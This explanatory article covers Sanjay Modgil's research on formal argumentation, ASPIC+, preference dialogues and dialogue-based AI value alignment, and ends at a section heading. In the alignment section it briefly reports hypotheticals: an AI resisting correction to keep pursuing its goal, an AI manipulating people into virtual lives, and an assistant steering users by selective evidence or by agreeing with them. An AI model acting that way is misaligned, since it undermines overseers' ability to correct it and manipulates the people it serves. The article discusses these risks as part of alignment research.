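# Sanjay Modgil on argumentation and dialogue as a route to AI alignment

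## Who is Sanjay Modgil, and how does formal argumentation work?

Sanjay Modgil is Reader in Artificial Intelligence at King's College London and a visiting professor in the philosophy department of the University of Milan. He works on formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which researchers record which arguments conflict and use that record to calculate which conclusions a reasoner may accept. Since 2017 he has argued that this logic can help with value alignment, the task of making an AI system's decisions accord with human values, because it gives people and machines a common way to reason about what ought to be done.

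Modgil's early work was on logic, often applied to medicine. In papers from 2005 and 2006, software agents argued over whether a donated organ was fit for transplant. In Modgil's list of publications, the turn to AI ethics comes in 2017, with a talk in Lisbon on the "value loading problem" and a paper on dialogue between humans and machines. Later entries deal with moral uncertainty and ethical debates, though Modgil has also continued to publish on pure logic. Modgil's stated long-term aim is to ensure that future AI systems make decisions in line with human values and preferences. A fuller statement on a King's College London page adds the hope that such systems may also improve people's own moral understanding when they face hard dilemmas.

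Modgil has also made one concrete proposal about regulation. In November 2023, shortly after the UK's AI Safety Summit, *Beyond silos* (Modgil, 2023) called for a "SAGE AI", named after the scientific group that advises the British government in emergencies. Anthropologists, philosophers, psychologists, economists and people from civil society would sit on it beside AI researchers. They would review research on AI's effects on society and advise regulators before companies release new systems. Modgil complained that the British, European and American proposals of the time had no central channel for such research. In a longer version of *Beyond Silos*, Modgil gives social media as the example behind the proposal, arguing that recommendation algorithms feed people what they already believe and so automate confirmation bias, the habit of attending to evidence that suits one's opinions. Confirmation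 bias is also part of Modgil's case for reasoning in dialogue.

### Conclusions that a reasoner can take back

In classical logic, new premises never remove an old conclusion. In an example from van Eemeren and colleagues' *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Edith goes to Vienna or Rome and does not go to Rome, so she goes to Vienna, whatever else we learn. In everyday reasoning, new information can force us to withdraw a conclusion. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they drop that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

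AI researchers developed many logics of this kind in the 1980s and early 1990s. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017) describes their common problem as how to arbitrate between conflicting pieces of information, which is also what people do when they argue. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung built a general theory on that similarity in a 1995 paper. The paper set off wide interest in the subject, although others were already working along similar lines, as *Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference* (Caminada and Giacomin, 2014) points out.

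### Dung's frameworks

An argumentation framework, as Dung defined it, is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. An attack is a conflict that runs from one argument to another. Dung deliberately ignored what the arguments contain, so his theory applies to any logic in which arguments and attacks can be defined.

The task is then to find extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not conflict and that together answer every attack on them. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. It defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that contains everything it defends is complete. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. A preferred extension is a complete set that no larger complete set contains.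 Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which suits a cautious reasoner, but it may have several preferred extensions, each a position someone could coherently hold.

Suppose there are three arguments, where C attacks B, B attacks A, and there are no other attacks. The set {A} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks B. The set {A, C} is admissible because C defends A by attacking B, and it is both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension. A reasoner who didn't know about C would accept B and reject A. Learning about C reverses that conclusion, which is how Dung's framework represents non-monotonic reasoning.

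If A and B attack each other and there is no third argument, each defends itself by attacking the other, so {A} and {B} are both preferred extensions. The grounded extension is empty because the empty set defends neither argument and is therefore complete. A sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that appear in every preferred extension, and so accepts nothing here. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that appears in at least one, and so may accept either A or B.

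Later researchers added a ranking of arguments, which can break the tie. They count an attack as a defeat unless the target is preferred to the attacker, and they evaluate arguments using only the defeats. If the reasoner prefers A to B, B still attacks A but no longer defeats it, while A still defeats B. Nothing defeats A, so {A} is the grounded extension and the only preferred extension, and cautious and bold reasoners both accept A.

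Dung and others proved that several established non-monotonic logics, including logic programming and Raymond Reiter's default logic, can be restated as argumentation frameworks. The conclusions of each logic are exactly the claims of the arguments accepted in a suitable framework.

### ASPIC+: looking inside the arguments

Because Dung's abstraction doesn't specify what an argument is made of, it can't guarantee that the accepted arguments add up to a sensible set of beliefs. Modgil developed ASPIC+ with Henry Prakken, a logician at Utrecht and Groningen, as a framework for building arguments from premises and rules and deciding which attacks succeed. Prakken published the first version in 2010. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) gives the corrected form of their joint version, which first appeared in 2013.

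Its rules are either strict or defeasible. Anyone who accepts the inputs of a strict rule must accept its output, while the output of a defeasible rule holds only if there is no good reason against it. Premises are either axioms, which nobody may attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion.

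Modgil and Prakken work through an example that uses only letters, but an invented story can show the same structure. The question is whether Ann attended Monday's meeting in London. Argument A starts from the attendance list, which includes Ann's name, and uses a defeasible rule to conclude that she was there. Argument B has two branches. In one, a hotel receipt suggests that Ann spent all of Monday in Paris. In the other, nobody has announced a change of date, so the meeting presumably took place on Monday. A strict rule that nobody can spend all of Monday in Paris and also attend a meeting in London that day joins the branches, giving the conclusion that Ann was not there.

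There are three ways to attack an argument in ASPIC+.

| Attack | Target | In Ann's case | Does the ranking matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining | an ordinary premise | The receipt is not genuine | Usually |
| Rebutting | the conclusion of a defeasible rule | Ann was not there, against "Ann was there" | Usually |
| Undercutting | a defeasible step of inference | A secretary copied the list from the invitations | No |

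The secretary's list removes the reason for thinking that Ann came, without showing that she stayed away. John Pollock's classic example, which Modgil and Prakken repeat, is an object that looks red under a red light. The light blocks the inference from looking red to being red, but it is no evidence that the object is some other colour. Because an undercutting attack is already a reason not to draw the inference, Modgil and Prakken let it succeed whatever the ranking. The word "usually" in the table covers a similar exception for assumptions that people make only because they have no evidence against them. For example, proof that someone moved the meeting defeats "nobody has announced a change" regardless of ranking.

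B rebuts A, but A cannot rebut B, because B's last step is strict. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a strict rule must also reject at least one of the claims it follows from. ASPIC+ therefore requires strict rules to have reversed versions. For example, one strict rule says that if Ann was at the meeting and the meeting was on Monday, then she was not in Paris all Monday. A reversed version says that if Ann was at the meeting and was in Paris all Monday, then the meeting was not on Monday. With these reversed rules, A can be extended to attack either branch of B.

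Preferences decide which attacks become defeats. The reasoner ranks rules and premises, then uses one of two principles to rank arguments. Under the "weakest link" principle, the reasoner compares all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises in the two arguments. Under the "last link" principle, the reasoner compares only the last defeasible rules, or the premises if there are no such rules. Suppose the reasoner trusts attendance lists more than hotel receipts and uses the last link. The receipt rule is among B's last defeasible steps and is weaker than the rule in A, so B does not defeat A. This results in two preferred extensions, both containing the conclusion that Ann was at the meeting. One includes the Monday date but not Paris, and the other includes Paris but not the date. No extension contains all three claims, which could not all be true.

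That last property is one of the rationality postulates, which Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed in 2007 as minimum standards for any such system. Whoever accepts an argument must also accept its parts. The accepted conclusions must include everything that follows from them by strict rules. They must be consistent, and must remain so when those strict consequences are added. Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ meets these standards provided that the axioms are consistent, the strict rules also hold in contrapositive form (if A implies B, then not-B implies not-A), and the ranking of arguments is what they call "reasonable". Among other things, a reasonable ranking never contains a group of arguments in which every member outranks the combination of all the others.

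Critics of preference-based argumentation gave an example that shows why an argument's inner structure matters. An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old replies that it is not a Stradivarius. The child's claim attacks the expert's argument, but the expert's final conclusion, about price, does not attack the child's claim. The child's attack fails because the expert is more reliable, so a system that handles only whole arguments accepts both, even though they contradict each other. In ASPIC+, the expert's argument contains a smaller one, that the violin is a Stradivarius, which defeats the child's argument.

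Consistency is a modest guarantee, of course. A reasoner with false premises or repugnant values can satisfy every postulate.

### The error and its correction

For some years, even the modest guarantee was flawed. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of Structured Argumentation for Prioritized Default Reasoning* (2014), Dung reported that ASPIC+ violated several key axioms, including the consistency postulate. Sjur Dyrkolbotn then wrote to Modgil and Prakken with a counterexample to a claim in their 2013 article, and Dung had published a variation on the same example. Modgil and Prakken explained and fixed the problem in their 2018 *Corrigendum*.

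Imagine four witness statements, p, q, r and s, where any three strictly imply that the fourth is false. The reasoner trusts p and q equally, and r and s equally, but has no view on how the first pair compares with the second. This gives eight arguments, consisting of the four statements themselves and four arguments that each use three statements against the fourth.

The 2013 article compared sets of premises by an "elitist" rule. One set ranked at or below another if it had an element that ranked at or below every element of the other, and strictly below if this held in one direction only. The set {p, q, r} ranked at or below {s} because r ranked at or below s. The reverse did not hold, because s would have had to rank at or below p, and the two were not ranked against each other. So {p, q, r} ranked strictly below {s}, and the argument against s failed. The other three attacks failed by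 the same calculation. With no defeats left, all eight arguments belonged to one extension, with the conclusions that p, q, r and s were each both true and false.

The inconsistency arose because the definition treated a tie as if one side were weaker. Nothing in {p, q, r} is weaker than s, since r is only equal to it. Modgil and Prakken fixed this by defining "strictly lower" directly, so that a set ranks strictly lower only if it has an element strictly weaker than every element of the other set. This definition goes back to Prakken's 2010 version. Under it, all four attacks succeed and the inconsistent extension disappears.

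They also found the error in the original proof. The 2013 article included a test meant to certify a way of comparing sets as safe. The test required some component of the losing argument to be no stronger than the target, and some component that the target did not match or fall below, but these could be different components. Here r met the first condition and p the second. Modgil and Prakken replaced the test and reproved the propositions that depended on it. The error did not affect the theorem that reasonable rankings give consistent conclusions, only the claim that the elitist comparison always produces a reasonable ranking. The repair answers Dung's charge about consistency, which was one part of a wider criticism. The error also suggests some caution about guarantees of this sort, since so much depended on the difference between "no stronger than" and "weaker than".

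### Arguing about the preferences themselves

The ranking comes from outside the logic. Somebody decides that attendance lists outrank hotel receipts before the logic is applied. In ethics, this leaves out a large part of the dispute, because people who agree on the facts often disagree about which value should come first.

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks go some way towards meeting this. Each argument promotes a value, and each "audience" has its own ordering of the values. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* (2008), Modgil and Bench-Capon discuss a ring of three arguments, one promoting life and two promoting property. The first argument from property attacks the argument from life, the second argument from property attacks the first, and the argument from life attacks the second. People who rank life above property accept the argument from life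 and the first argument from property, while people with the opposite ranking accept the argument from life and the second. Both audiences accept the argument from life, so there is no need to settle the ranking before accepting it. But they disagree about the two arguments from property, and a framework that takes each ordering as given cannot include reasons for changing it. Modgil and Bench-Capon cite the philosopher John Searle's point that people more often arrive at an ordering of preferences through practical reasoning than start with one.

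Modgil's answer is the extended argumentation framework, presented in "Reasoning About Preferences in Argumentation Frameworks" (2009), which won a prominent paper award from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. In this framework, arguments can attack other attacks as well as other arguments. An argument that A is preferable to B attacks B's attack on A, rather than A or B itself, and so stops that attack from being a defeat. Two arguments that express opposite preferences attack each other, and a further argument can support one of them by attacking the other's attack on it. Whether one argument defeats another therefore depends on which preference arguments the reasoner accepts.

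Modgil and Bench-Capon explain the mechanism with two people who disagree about the weather in London. The table follows the discussion as it grows.

| Argument added | What it attacks | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| A: it will be dry, since the BBC forecast sunshine. B: it will be wet, since CNN forecast rain | each other | {A} and {B} |
| C: the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN | B's attack on A | {A, C} |
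| C′: statistics show that CNN is more accurate | A's attack on B; C and C′ also attack each other | {A, C} and {B, C′} |
| E: statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than instincts about trust | C's attack on C′ | {B, C′, E} |

In the last row, nothing attacks E, so E is accepted. E disables C's attack on C′, but C′'s attack on C still works, so C′ defeats C. Because C′ is accepted, A's attack on B fails. B then defeats A, which C no longer protects, and the conclusion is that it will be wet. The paper's printed text gives this extension as {B, D, E}, but the example has no argument D, and under the paper's definitions the middle member must be C′.

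In these frameworks, an argument can defend itself by attacking its attacker, but that counter-attack may itself be attacked. Modgil therefore requires the defending set to also answer any preference argument that would disable its counter-attacks, and to answer the challenges to those answers in turn. C fails this condition in the last row because E disables its counter-attack on C′ and no argument on C's side answers E.

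Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that a framework arranged in levels, with arguments about the world at the bottom, preferences above them and preferences between preferences above those, can be translated into an ordinary Dung framework. The novelty of such frameworks is therefore partly one of presentation. The translation replaces each attack of A on B with a chain: A attacks "A is not acceptable", which attacks "A defeats B", which attacks B. A preference argument then attacks "A defeats B". The same arguments come out justified, so existing methods for Dung's frameworks still apply. The framework can become very large if it includes every possible ordering of values, since the number of orderings grows as the factorial of the number of values, and ten values have more than three and a half million.

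In *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), Modgil and Prakken combined this idea with ASPIC+. Preference arguments have their own premises and rules, and several together can disable one attack. For example, one argument might rank a rule above its rival while another does the same for a second rule. Modgil and Prakken prove that the combined framework satisfies the rationality postulates, so people can argue about the ranking without losing the guarantee of consistency.

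None of this guarantees agreement. The weather dispute is settled only because nobody answers E. If the first speaker replies that the statistics come from another country and are no guide to London, and nobody rebuts this, the reply defeats E. C's attack on C′ is then restored, and there are again two preferred extensions, one dry and one wet. In a moral dispute, the top level might hold two conflicting principles with no further argument for either, and the framework would then return both positions and leave the choice open. It can still show at which level the disagreement lies and which new argument would settle it. Someone has to supply new arguments, so Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* (2017) applies the extended frameworks to persuasion dialogues, in which the participants supply the arguments, and the preferences between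 them, as they talk.

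## How would a person and an AI reason together in dialogue?

Modgil argued for dialogue before he worked on AI ethics. In 2011 he and Francesca Toni, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, led a working group in a European research network on "agreement technologies", which help people and programs reach agreements. In *Call for contributions to chapter on argumentation* (Oren, 2011), they asked colleagues what argumentation offers that competing approaches lack. The resulting chapter, *The Added Value of Argumentation* (Modgil, Toni and colleagues, 2013), has nineteen authors and an introduction by Modgil.

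### Why arguing might help people agree

Modgil starts from the idea that people who need to reach an agreement usually have a conflict to resolve first, and that giving reasons can resolve conflicts that offers alone cannot. In his example, a buyer rejects a seller's offer of a Renault. If the two could only make, accept and reject offers, the seller would have to try another car. But because the buyer gives a reason, which is that French cars are unsafe, the seller can reply that Renault has won a European Union award for the safest car, and the buyer then accepts the offer.

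Modgil also hoped that argumentation would connect human and machine reasoning. People debate by defending arguments with counter-attacks, which is the core idea of Dung's theory, and several established logics work the same way. A program that uses such a logic could therefore present its reasoning as arguments that people can inspect, and could take their arguments as input. Ivan Bratko and Martin Možina's part of the chapter describes a program that learns from people's arguments. An expert explains why individual training examples do or do not belong in their class, and the program looks for rules that fit both the data and the expert's reasons. Experts find it easier to explain one case than to state general rules, and when a reason contradicts the data, they have to correct one or the other.

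The chapter supports its claims mostly with applications like this one. It also calls for benchmark libraries, the subject of *Benchmark libraries for argumentation* (Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues, 2013), which are shared collections of test problems for programs that process Dung's frameworks. Researchers have since assembled several, including the suites from an international competition that Mailly and Maratea (2019) describe in *Assessment of benchmarks for abstract argumentation*. These collections can measure how well a program computes extensions, but not whether arguing helps people agree.

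### How an argument becomes a dialogue

Logicians already had a game for checking a single argument. A proponent puts the argument forward, an opponent attacks it, and the proponent wins by answering every attack. Both players draw on a framework that lists all the arguments in advance. Modgil explains that a dialogue relaxes the game in two ways. The participants build arguments from their private beliefs, and they can make a bare claim, ask why something is so, concede a point or retract one, as well as attack.

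Everything the participants assert goes into a public store of commitments, which either side may use. Modgil illustrates the rules with a dialogue in letters. In an invented example with the same pattern, Tom and Sue are discussing who should chair an interview.

| Move | Replies to | Content | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tom) | – | Maria can chair Friday's interview, since she is free that day and knows the job | winning |
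| 2 (Sue) | 1 | Asks why Maria is free | losing |
| 3 (Tom) | 2 | Her diary is empty | winning |
| 4 (Sue) | 3 | Asks why he thinks so | losing |
| 5 (Tom) | 2 | She said that she keeps Fridays free | losing |
| 6 (Sue) | 5 | She is on leave on Friday, so she isn't free | winning |
| 7 (Tom) | 4 | If she is on leave, her diary will be empty | winning |

Each move is marked as winning or losing, starting from the last replies and working upwards. A move is winning if every attacking reply to it is losing, so a move with no replies is winning. Counter-arguments count as attacks. So do "why?" questions, because the speaker must answer them with a reason, which in turn attacks the question. Here moves 6 and 7 are winning because they have no replies. Move 6 defeats move 5 and move 7 answers move 4, so move 3 is winning. Sue's first question therefore has a good answer, and Tom's opening claim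 is winning. Concessions and retractions don't change the marks, but someone who has conceded a point can no longer ask why it is true.

The store changes as the dialogue goes on. After move 3, Tom's premises are that the diary is empty and that Maria knows the job. Move 4 removes the diary premise because Tom hasn't yet justified it. In move 7 he justifies it with Sue's information about the leave, which also becomes one of his premises.

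Tom's victory is absurd because Maria is on leave. Sue has used this fact against move 5 but not against move 3. If she also uses it against move 3 and Tom has no answer, move 3 becomes a losing move. Both answers to her first question will then have failed, so the opening claim fails too.

### The guarantee and its condition

Sue's oversight shows why the main theorem about such dialogues needs a condition. Let B be everything the participants have asserted and still stand by. If they play "logically perfectly", then:

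some move claiming α is winning ⇔ B |~ α

The right-hand side means that α follows non-monotonically from B, because α is the claim of an accepted argument in the framework built from B. The left-to-right direction is soundness, meaning that the dialogue establishes only claims that B supports, and the right-to-left direction is completeness, meaning that it establishes all of them. Perfect play means the participants make every permitted move they can build from B. Prakken proved a result of this kind in 2005 for the grounded extension, the more cautious standard.

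Real conversations stop well short of perfect play. Software could help by showing participants who is currently winning and which moves they would have to answer to change that, as Modgil proposes for students' debates. But the guarantee covers only what people have said. If Sue knows about the leave but doesn't mention it, the theorem still holds, because Tom's claim follows from B.

Prakken's result also assumes a fixed ranking of arguments. To let people argue about the ranking, Modgil added a "prefer" move, in which a participant argues that the argument under attack is stronger than its attacker. This makes "why?" questions harder to handle. Answering one adds premises to an argument, which may weaken it under the weakest-link principle, so an attack that succeeded at first might fail once its author has supported it. Prakken had assumed that supporting an attack never weakens it. In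 Modgil's protocol, a preference counts only if it concerns the fullest version of the attack so far. If the attacker then extends the argument, the old preference lapses and the defender must argue for a new one.

Modgil also barred the opponent from repeating an attack that the proponent has already answered in the same line of dispute, because otherwise two arguments that attack each other could alternate forever. He conjectured that under these rules the marks agree with the preferred extensions, provided that the proponent's winning moves don't conflict with one another, but he left the proof for later. Seven years later, *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) still listed soundness and completeness for dialogues about preferences as a research goal.

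### Inquiry instead of persuasion

Modgil designed the 2017 protocol for persuasion dialogues, in which each side tries to win the other over. He chose this kind because other kinds of dialogue often contain it. By 2024 he and his co-authors had come to think that persuasion was the wrong model for people and AI systems reasoning together. It is adversarial, and a participant who wants to win has little reason to help the other side. The Renault seller gains nothing by mentioning a fault in the brakes.

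Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose inquiry dialogues, in which the participants build and test arguments together to find the best-supported answer. These need different rules from persuasion dialogues, where each argument has one author, because several participants in an inquiry can supply parts of the same argument. For example, a patient might know which side effects she could live with, and an AI system might have data on how often each drug causes them. They would need to combine this information to construct the argument for one of the drugs. Participants in an inquiry may also attack their own arguments, which persuasion protocols forbid.

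The guarantee requires participants to be honest and to make every move the protocol allows. The shared aim also makes these conditions easier to accept. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider them reasonable for people who are collaborating, but whether an AI can be assumed to meet them is a further question. Few researchers have formalized inquiry. The main exception Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite is a 2009 system by Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter, in which software agents challenge arguments and construct them together.

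### Schemes and critical questions

A protocol defines which moves are legal but not which are worth making. To guide that choice, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, and the critical questions that test them. Their main scheme is the argument for action: in circumstances S, doing a certain act will achieve goal G and so promote value V. Some of its sixteen critical questions, such as whether S is really the case, require whoever put forward the argument to support it. Others, such as whether the act would demote some other value, suggest a counter-argument.

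In one example, an AI assistant offers its user a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami, both within budget. The user prefers Miami. The assistant asks why, and the user says that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. Formally, each resort has an argument for action, and the two arguments attack each other. The user's reason is an argument from expert opinion, a scheme with its own critical questions, and it defeats the argument for Dubai. The argument for Miami remains undefeated, so the assistant plans that trip. Ideally, it also remembers the user's concern for next time.

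The assistant could have asked about labour practices in Miami, since the critical question about other values applies to both resorts. Choosing the right question at the right moment is one of the paper's open problems, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest searching through possible continuations of the dialogue, as in a game.

General schemes can also be too vague to be useful. Modgil and his colleagues found this when they built a system to help clinicians discuss organ transplants, and had to write schemes specifically about the safety of medical actions. The 2024 paper calls for similar specialised schemes for ethics, including "metalevel" schemes for reasoning about which ethical consideration should take priority.

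### A dialogue about abortion, line by line

The paper's longest example is a conversation between a user and "SocrAPP", an imaginary Socratic language model. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the status of the user's claim at lines 9 and 10, and its status at the other lines follows from the rules described above.

In line 1 the user proposes making abortion illegal, and the claim stands because nobody has challenged it yet. It falls in line 2, when SocrAPP asks why, and stands again in line 3, when the user answers that abortion ends a life early. SocrAPP then asks "So?" (line 4), and the claim falls until the user adds that all humans have a right to life (line 5). The user's proposal is now a complete argument, a variant of the argument for action that appeals to a right instead of a value.

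One critical question for this variant is whether the action would violate some other right. In line 6, SocrAPP uses it to ask about a woman's right to choose. This is only the outline of an objection, so the claim still stands while the user asks what SocrAPP means (line 7). In line 8, SocrAPP completes the objection by saying that a ban would violate the right to choose. The two complete arguments now attack each other and neither is preferred, so each defeats the other and the claim is no longer established. In line 9, the user replies that the right to life takes precedence. The user's argument now defeats SocrAPP's without being defeated by it, so the claim stands again. SocrAPP then asks why the right to life takes precedence (line 10), and the claim is again no longer established. To restore it, the user must give a reason for the ranking.

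That is a demanding requirement for someone who regards the ranking as basic. Modgil's 2017 protocol would let a speaker answer "why?" by restating the premise, which would then count again. The user also never asks SocrAPP why women have a right to choose, although that question would defeat the objection in the same way. A user who played perfectly would have asked it, but the outcome of a real conversation may depend on which side is better at asking questions.

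People often have no further argument for ranking one right above another, so the example moves on to consequences. When asked for evidence on the good and bad effects of legalising or banning abortion, SocrAPP links to studies showing that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, and to articles discussing those studies. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that SocrAPP should help the user explore ethical positions without trying to persuade them of any one. Yet the only finding in the example counts against the user's proposal. An AI could steer a conversation by choosing evidence in this way, even if every move followed the rules of the dialogue.

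### Filling in what people leave out

Lines 2 to 5 show how much people leave unsaid. Logicians call an argument with missing parts an enthymeme, and the missing part can determine which claim the argument attacks. In Modgil's example, Paul says that Tony Blair is no longer a public figure and that information about his affair is not in the public interest, so newspapers should not publish it. Trevor replies, "but Blair is UN envoy for the Middle East". The word "but" signals an objection, though Trevor might mean that Blair is still a public figure, that the affair is a matter of public interest, or that newspapers should publish the information. The system should notice the ambiguity and prompt Paul to ask Trevor what he means.

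This part of the programme is further along than the work on preferences. Modgil's *Recent Publications* lists three papers on it from 2020 to 2022, written with Andreas Xydis, Christopher Hampson and Elizabeth Black. According to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, this work has produced sound and complete inquiry dialogues that handle enthymemes and are based on the standard version of ASPIC+, which has a fixed ranking. The next step is to combine these dialogues with Modgil's protocol for arguing about preferences, both of which SocrAPP would need.

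### Contradictions and limited reasoners

SocrAPP could also have tried a move Socrates made famous. Suppose it asks after line 5 whether the user supports the death penalty, and the user says yes. SocrAPP can then point out that this contradicts the claim that all humans have a right to life. The user might respond by narrowing the claim to all humans except those who have taken a life.

Standard argumentation based on classical logic does not allow this move, because it requires every argument to have consistent premises from the start. It also forbids superfluous premises and assumes that reasoners can construct every argument their beliefs allow. No real reasoner can meet all these requirements. Even in propositional logic, checking whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises is probably intractable in general, and in first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no procedure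 gives an answer in every case.

Modgil and Marcello D'Agostino, a philosopher at the University of Milan, set out an alternative in *A Rational Account of Classical Logic Argumentation for Real-World Agents* (D'Agostino and Modgil, 2016). They distinguish premises a speaker is committed to from those the speaker merely supposes for the sake of argument. An argument has the form (Δ, Γ, φ), where Δ contains the commitments, Γ contains the suppositions, and φ is the conclusion. Opponents can attack only the commitments. Someone who says "supposing only what you have told me, you contradict yourself" is making the argument (∅, Γ, ⊥), where ∅ is the empty set and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. This argument has no commitments, so nothing can defeat it, and it succeeds however the premises are ranked. SocrAPP's charge has this form only if the user also accepts that execution violates the right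 to life, because without that premise the user's statements do not yet contradict each other.

The distinction lets reasoners skip the computationally demanding checks. If someone has one argument for q and another for not-q, they need only combine the premises of the two arguments and derive a contradiction. No acceptable set of arguments can then rest on all those premises. D'Agostino and Modgil showed that reasoners who can manage a few simple steps of this kind still satisfy the rationality postulates, under some conditions on how they rank arguments.

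Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025), in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, give an example in which the distinction between supposing a claim and being committed to it changes the answer. A researcher would rather attend conferences A and B than conference C, and going to both A and B would leave no time for C. But the budget of £2,000 doesn't cover both A and B. The objection to going to C is that going to A and B rules it out. The reply is, "Suppose you go to A. Then you can't afford B." Because the reply only supposes A, nobody can attack it by arguing against A. In the standard approach, the reply would commit the speaker to A, so an argument that starts from B and rules out A would attack it, and a cautious reasoner could not reach any conclusion about C. With suppositions, the cautious reasoner accepts C and leaves the choice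 between A and B open.

Van Berkel and colleagues compare this kind of argumentation with Preferred Subtheories, an established method by Gerhard Brewka that takes beliefs in order of priority and keeps as many as consistency allows. For credulous reasoning with preferred extensions, the two give the same conclusions. For cautious reasoning with the grounded extension, they prove that argumentation is sound, meaning that it reaches only Brewka's sceptical conclusions, and give a counterexample showing that it can miss some of them. *Extending Dialectical Classical Logic Argumentation with Unrestricted Rebut and Occam Razor Defeats* (D'Agostino and Modgil, 2024) extends the approach with further kinds of attack, including direct clashes between two conclusions. *A Nonmonotonic Proof Theory for Dialectical Argumentation Under Bounded Resources* (van Berkel and Modgil, 2024) adds a proof system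 for constructing and evaluating the arguments.

The 2025 results are about what follows from a given set of beliefs, and van Berkel and colleagues present them as groundwork for dialogues between people and AI systems. Such dialogues would also need rules for what happens after someone exposes a contradiction. The existing work can show that the user's views on abortion and the death penalty conflict, but Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet model how the user's beliefs should change in response.

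## Why does Modgil think dialogue can align AI, and how does it differ from RLHF and debate?

In his 2017 position paper *Dialogical Scaffolding*, Modgil argues for aligning AI through dialogue. He argues that AI systems could improve people's reasoning by challenging it, and that the same conversations would let people bring their values into the systems' decisions.

### The argument of 2017

Modgil's argument starts from a worry, shared by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that a capable system may do exactly what its operator asked and still cause harm, because learning systems find unforeseen ways to reach a goal. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to keep itself running and resist correction, since both make success more likely. Modgil's example is an AI told to maximise human happiness. If happiness depends mostly on brain chemistry and only slightly on outward circumstances,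 the AI might develop virtual reality and manipulate people into living more and more of their lives online, for their own benefit. People would disagree about how bad that is, so even judging the outcome takes ethical reasoning.

Programmers could try to write human values into an AI system, either as a numerical function to maximise or as explicit moral rules. Modgil considers this an unsolved problem, especially for unprecedented dilemmas. The alternative is to let the system learn values as it goes. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what people do and infers the goals that would explain it, and it may also ask them questions. Modgil objects that this assumes people's actions reveal their values and that people know enough to settle ethical questions. But someone who worries about the climate may still drive to work every day, and people often don't know what to think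 about new technologies.

Modgil concludes that people and AI systems should argue through hard moral questions together, as people already do among themselves. He cites the British government's committee on human fertilisation and embryology, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which led to an Act of Parliament in 1990. In such a dialogue, the AI would contribute information and foresight, and people would contribute values. Modgil calls this "value deliberation", as opposed to "value learning", and expects it to continue indefinitely, much as societies gradually acquire norms. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) similarly define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Modgil returned to the subject in *Many Kinds of Minds are Better than One*, a 2018 workshop paper.

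The criticism of learning from behaviour is good. Researchers can build models that allow for human error, but behaviour alone can't show whether the driver cares more about convenience than about the climate or is failing to live up to her values. Asking her might show which is true. The case for dialogue is weaker. If people often can't settle moral questions, there is also reason to doubt that another conversation will settle them. The Warnock committee could only advise, and Parliament had to pass an Act to make the result binding even on people who disagreed.

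### Why argue instead of thinking alone?

The psychological support for Modgil's view comes from *Why do humans reason?* (2011), in which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved to serve communication. Listeners risk being misled, so they check whether a claim fits what they already believe and whether the speaker deserves trust. Speakers who want to be believed therefore have to give reasons. On this theory, we would expect a speaker preparing a case to show confirmation bias, and this bias does less damage when someone else is looking for the flaws.

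Some of their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, but 80% did in groups. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only once the others had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong.

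Once someone explains the answer to the Wason task, everyone can see that it is right, but few moral questions have answers like that. Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win even when a problem has no provable solution, but they say this doesn't always mean the truth wins. They still credit public argument with moral achievements such as the abolition of slavery, though this is a historical judgement, not an experimental result.

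The benefit also depends on disagreement. When group members already agree, they give one another more reasons for their shared opinion and come to hold it more strongly. An AI that had learned to agree with its user would have the same effect.

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that even if reasoning began as argument, people came to use it for reflection and for weighing consequences. Modgil can accept this because his argument requires only that dialogue improves on solitary thought.

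Another of Mercier and Sperber's examples fits Modgil's case less well. Participants in one experiment could choose a two-dollar chocolate shaped like a cockroach or a smaller, heart-shaped one worth 50 cents. Although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more, 68% chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber argue that this is because size and price are easy to give as reasons, while disgust seems irrational. They also report that people rely more on reasons when they know their decisions will become public. An assistant that keeps asking "why?" puts its user in a similar position, and might learn the values she finds easiest to defend instead of the ones she holds.

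### Learning values by asking

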